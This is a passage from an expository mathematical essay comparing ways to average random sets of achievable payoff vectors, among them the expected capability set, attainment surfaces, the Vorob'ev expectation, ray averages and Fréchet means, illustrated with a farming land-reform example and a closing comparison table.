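The expected capability set is never too optimistic for someone who uses a weighted total, because the average set is exactly right for that person and dominates the expected capability set. It is never too pessimistic for someone who needs fixed proportions, because that person's best quantities in different states are multiples of a single bundle, so they are always ranked and the definition allows their average. In the last row it is too optimistic, because (2, 5) is the average of (2, 7) and (2, 3), and the person can't use all 7 units in state 1.

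Additivity fails too. Suppose one plot of land yields (2, 0) in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while another yields nothing in state 1 and (0, 2) in state 2. Their expected capability sets are {(1, 0)} and {(0, 1)}, which add up to {(1, 1)}, but the expected capability set for an owner of both plots is {(1, 0), (0, 1)}. An estate's total value therefore depends on whether the analyst assesses it plot by plot or as a whole.

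### When to use which

Fayard and colleagues would reply that the two sets have different purposes. They recommend the expected capability set for a single person facing several possible states, only one of which will occur. A policy-maker should not expect that person to reach a combination that no state offers. They reserve the average set for populations.

For a population, they also advise keeping the dominated vectors, because citizens choose what suits them and the resulting regional total may be inefficient. If half the citizens have the menu from state 1 and choose b, and the other half have the menu from state 2 and choose a, the average per person is (3.5, 3.5).

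The reply fairly describes what one person may count on, if "count on" means not hoping for the impossible rather than having a guarantee. The vector (2, 5) is in the expected capability set, but in state 2 nobody can score 5 on the second criterion. A person can get only (3, 3) or less in every state. The set also doesn't describe what a plan yields on average, so anyone who adds up payoffs over time or across people should use the average set instead.

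Both sets appear in the farming case. Fayard and colleagues compare the present division of the land with a reform that gives Alice and Bob each half of the terraces and half of the valley. They conclude that both farmers benefit, because most of the expected capability set after the reform lies above each farmer's old one. The reform does not change the average of the two farmers' sets within each kind of weather, because the region still has the same land.

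How much the farmers gain depends on what they value. If harvests are proportional to the area planted, then for any weights on rice and wine, the farmers' best weighted totals add up to the same amount before and after the reform. If Alice and Bob share those weights, one can gain in expectation only if the other loses as much. Both can gain when they value a more balanced choice of crops in each year. Families who eat what they grow benefit from that balance, but the benefit mostly disappears for farmers who can sell one crop and buy the other at fixed prices.

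### A conflict no average can avoid

The expected capability set fails to match the expected vector even when each state has one outcome. This was the price of its upper limit. Molchanov (1998), in *Averaging of Random Sets and Binary Images*, lists properties that a reasonable average might have and points out that some of them are incompatible. Two are enough to force (4.5, 4.5) back in:

- If every achievable set contains a single vector, the average is the expected vector.
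- If the achievable set grows in every state, the average grows or stays the same.

If the vectors of any one plan were the only achievable ones, the average would be that plan's expected vector, by the first property. When the other options are restored, the new average still contains that vector, by the second property. An average with both properties must therefore contain the expected vectors of all plans, and so contain the whole average set.

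Anyone who wants to exclude (4.5, 4.5) has to give up one of the two. Fayard and colleagues give up the first and keep a version of the second. For a decision-maker, the second seems the right one to keep, since an average that got worse when every menu improved would be a poor guide to policy. But without the first, the result no longer agrees with expected utility for people who have weights.

### Attainment surfaces and the Vorob'ev expectation

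Mathematicians who study random sets have developed other averages, mostly for shapes and images. Molchanov explains the usual method with a random animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. No animal is the average of the two, but we can average features such as weight and tail length and look for an animal that matches those averages. For sets, the features might be support values, distances, or the probability of covering each point. Matching the average support values gives the average set, or its convex hull if the sets are not convex.

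For a decision-maker, the most useful of the other features is the probability of reaching a target payoff vector. The *attainment function* gives, for each payoff vector x, the probability that the achievable set contains a vector at least as high as x on every criterion. In the running example, it is 1 for targets up to (3, 3), which can be reached in both states. It is 1/2 for targets that can be reached in only one state, such as (2, 7), and 0 for (4.5, 4.5).

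Researchers who test optimization algorithms use the same function, because many algorithms make random choices and find a different Pareto frontier on each run. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (2024) defines the estimate of the function at a given point as the fraction of runs that attain that point. The boundary of the region where the function is at least some level is an *attainment surface*, or a curve if there are two criteria. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) recommends the median surface (level 0.5) to summarize an algorithm's performance, and other levels for optimistic and pessimistic assessments.

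The *Vorob'ev expectation* is the region inside an attainment surface, with the level chosen so that the region's area (or volume, with three criteria) equals the average area of the random set. Binois, Ginsbourger and Roustant (2015), in *Quantifying uncertainty on Pareto fronts with Gaussian process conditional simulations*, applied it to frontiers known only from a few compute-intensive calculations. *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget* (2017) does the same for designing a wire-drawing process. It also maps the probability that each point lies in exactly one of the Vorob'ev expectation and the true region, which shows where the frontier is most uncertain.

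A finite list of vectors has no area, so the method has to use dominated regions. In the running example, counting only non-negative scores, each state's dominated region has an area of 18, so the average area is also 18. Only two regions are available. The targets that are certain to be achievable cover an area of 9, and those that are achievable with a probability of at least 1/2 cover 27. Both areas differ from the average by 9.

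Molchanov's definition settles such cases by taking the smallest region whose area is at least the average. Here that is the union of the two dominated regions, with area 27, so the average includes everything achievable in either state. The other standard justification for the Vorob'ev expectation does not single out one set in this example. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024) note in *Random Pareto front surfaces* that, among all sets with the average area, the Vorob'ev expectation has the smallest expected mismatch with the random set, where the mismatch is the area that belongs to one set but not the other. In the example, every set of area 18 that contains the intersection of the two dominated regions and lies within their union has an expected mismatch of 9, including the dominated region of either state.

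A slight change in the probabilities removes the tie, but the Vorob'ev expectation is then just the dominated region of the more likely state. It is state 2's region when state 1 has probability 0.49, and state 1's region for every probability from 0.51 to 1. The average set changes smoothly over the same range, so it is much better for studying sensitivity to the probabilities. The Vorob'ev expectation works best when there are many states and the area inside the attainment surfaces changes gradually with the level.

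Area is also a questionable measure of value. Trappler (2026), in *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties*, chooses a limited number of designs to make the expected area of their dominated region as large as possible, and shows that this amounts to maximizing the size of the Vorob'ev expectation. For a single design with two criteria, Trappler derives

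expected area = area dominated by the expected vector + covariance of the two scores.

The covariance is positive if the scores tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For equal chances of (2, 7) and (7, 2), the expected vector (4.5, 4.5) dominates an area of 20.25 and the covariance is −6.25, so the expected area is 14. Using expected area therefore penalizes plans like this one, where one score is high when the other is low. The result can also change with the reference point from which the area is measured.

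### Averaging along rays

Tu and colleagues propose a different average of random frontiers. They draw a ray from the reference point in every direction that increases all the criteria. In each state, they measure how far the ray goes before it leaves the dominated region, and they average these distances over the states. The points at the average distances form the new frontier. They prove that it is always a valid frontier, meaning that no point on it is worse than another on every criterion. It takes much less computation than the Vorob'ev expectation, and in one of their examples the two frontiers look almost the same.

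If the rays start at zero, this average gives the expected number of bundles someone can get. Each ray represents a bundle with fixed proportions, and its length is proportional to the number of bundles available. Along the ray for one unit of the first good and two of the second, the running example offers 2 bundles in state 1 and 1.5 in state 2. The average is 1.75 bundles, or (1.75, 3.5), which matches the true value in the table above.

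Averaging along rays also satisfies both limits set by Fayard and colleagues, because the average of several lengths lies between the shortest and the longest. The resulting set never goes beyond the expected capability set, because points on the same ray can always be ranked. Someone who likes the two limits but wants a simpler definition could use this method instead. Its main weakness is that the frontier depends on the reference point, since rays that start somewhere other than zero represent different proportions.

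### Distance averages and Fréchet means

The *distance average*, which Molchanov considers the most versatile choice for image analysis, starts from the distance between each point and the nearest point of the random set. The method averages this distance over the states and keeps the points where the average does not exceed a threshold. The threshold is chosen to make the distances to the new set as close as possible to the average distances. If the set is equally likely to be the single vector (2, 7) or the single vector (7, 2), every point on the segment between them has the same average distance, 3.54, and all other points have a higher average. The distance average is the whole segment. It reasonably describes where the set tends to be, but not what to expect from an act.

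A *Fréchet mean* is a set with the lowest expected squared distance to the random set. For ordinary numbers, this is the usual mean. For sets, it depends on how we measure distance. *Random sets from the perspective of metric statistics* proves that, for convex sets, the Fréchet mean is the average set if the squared distance is the squared difference between support functions, added up over all directions. This is because the mean support value minimizes the expected squared difference in each direction. The result fails for sets that are not convex, because a set and its convex hull have the same support function, so the distance between them is zero.

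The Hausdorff distance can distinguish them, but then the mean may not be unique. Suppose there is one criterion, and the achievable set is equally likely to be the whole interval from 0 to 1 or only its two endpoints. The average set is the whole interval. One Fréchet mean is the outer quarters, from 0 to 1/4 and from 3/4 to 1, and another is the pair {1/4, 3/4}. Both are 1/4 away from each possible set. (Molchanov's survey gives 0.4 and 0.6 as the ends of the gap, but that set has a higher expected squared distance, 0.085 instead of 0.0625.) Neither mean contains 1/2, although a plan that takes 0 in one state and 1 in the other has that expected score. The Fréchet mean under this distance equals the expected vector when each state has a single outcome, so it cannot always grow with the achievable sets.

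Molchanov notes in *Random Closed Sets* that averages designed for non-convex sets lack the convenient mathematics of the usual average. The table compares them on four properties. "Matches the expected vector" refers to the case where each state has a single outcome. "Within the union" means the average contains only vectors that someone could match or exceed in at least one state.

| Average | Matches the expected vector | Unaffected by splitting a state | Within the union | Additive | Question it answers |
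|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average set | Yes | If the sets are convex | No | Yes | What can a plan yield on average? |
| Expected capability set | If the outcomes are ranked | Yes | Yes | No | What can one person hope for without exceeding what every state offers? |
| Ray average | If the outcomes lie on one ray | Yes | Yes | No | How many bundles in fixed proportions can someone expect? |
| Attainment surface | No | Yes | Yes | No | Which targets can someone reach with a given probability? |
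| Vorob'ev expectation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Which region of average size holds the likeliest targets? |
| Distance average | No | Yes | No | No | Where does the set tend to lie? |
| Fréchet mean (Hausdorff) | Yes | Yes | No | Not in general | Which set is closest to all the possible sets? |
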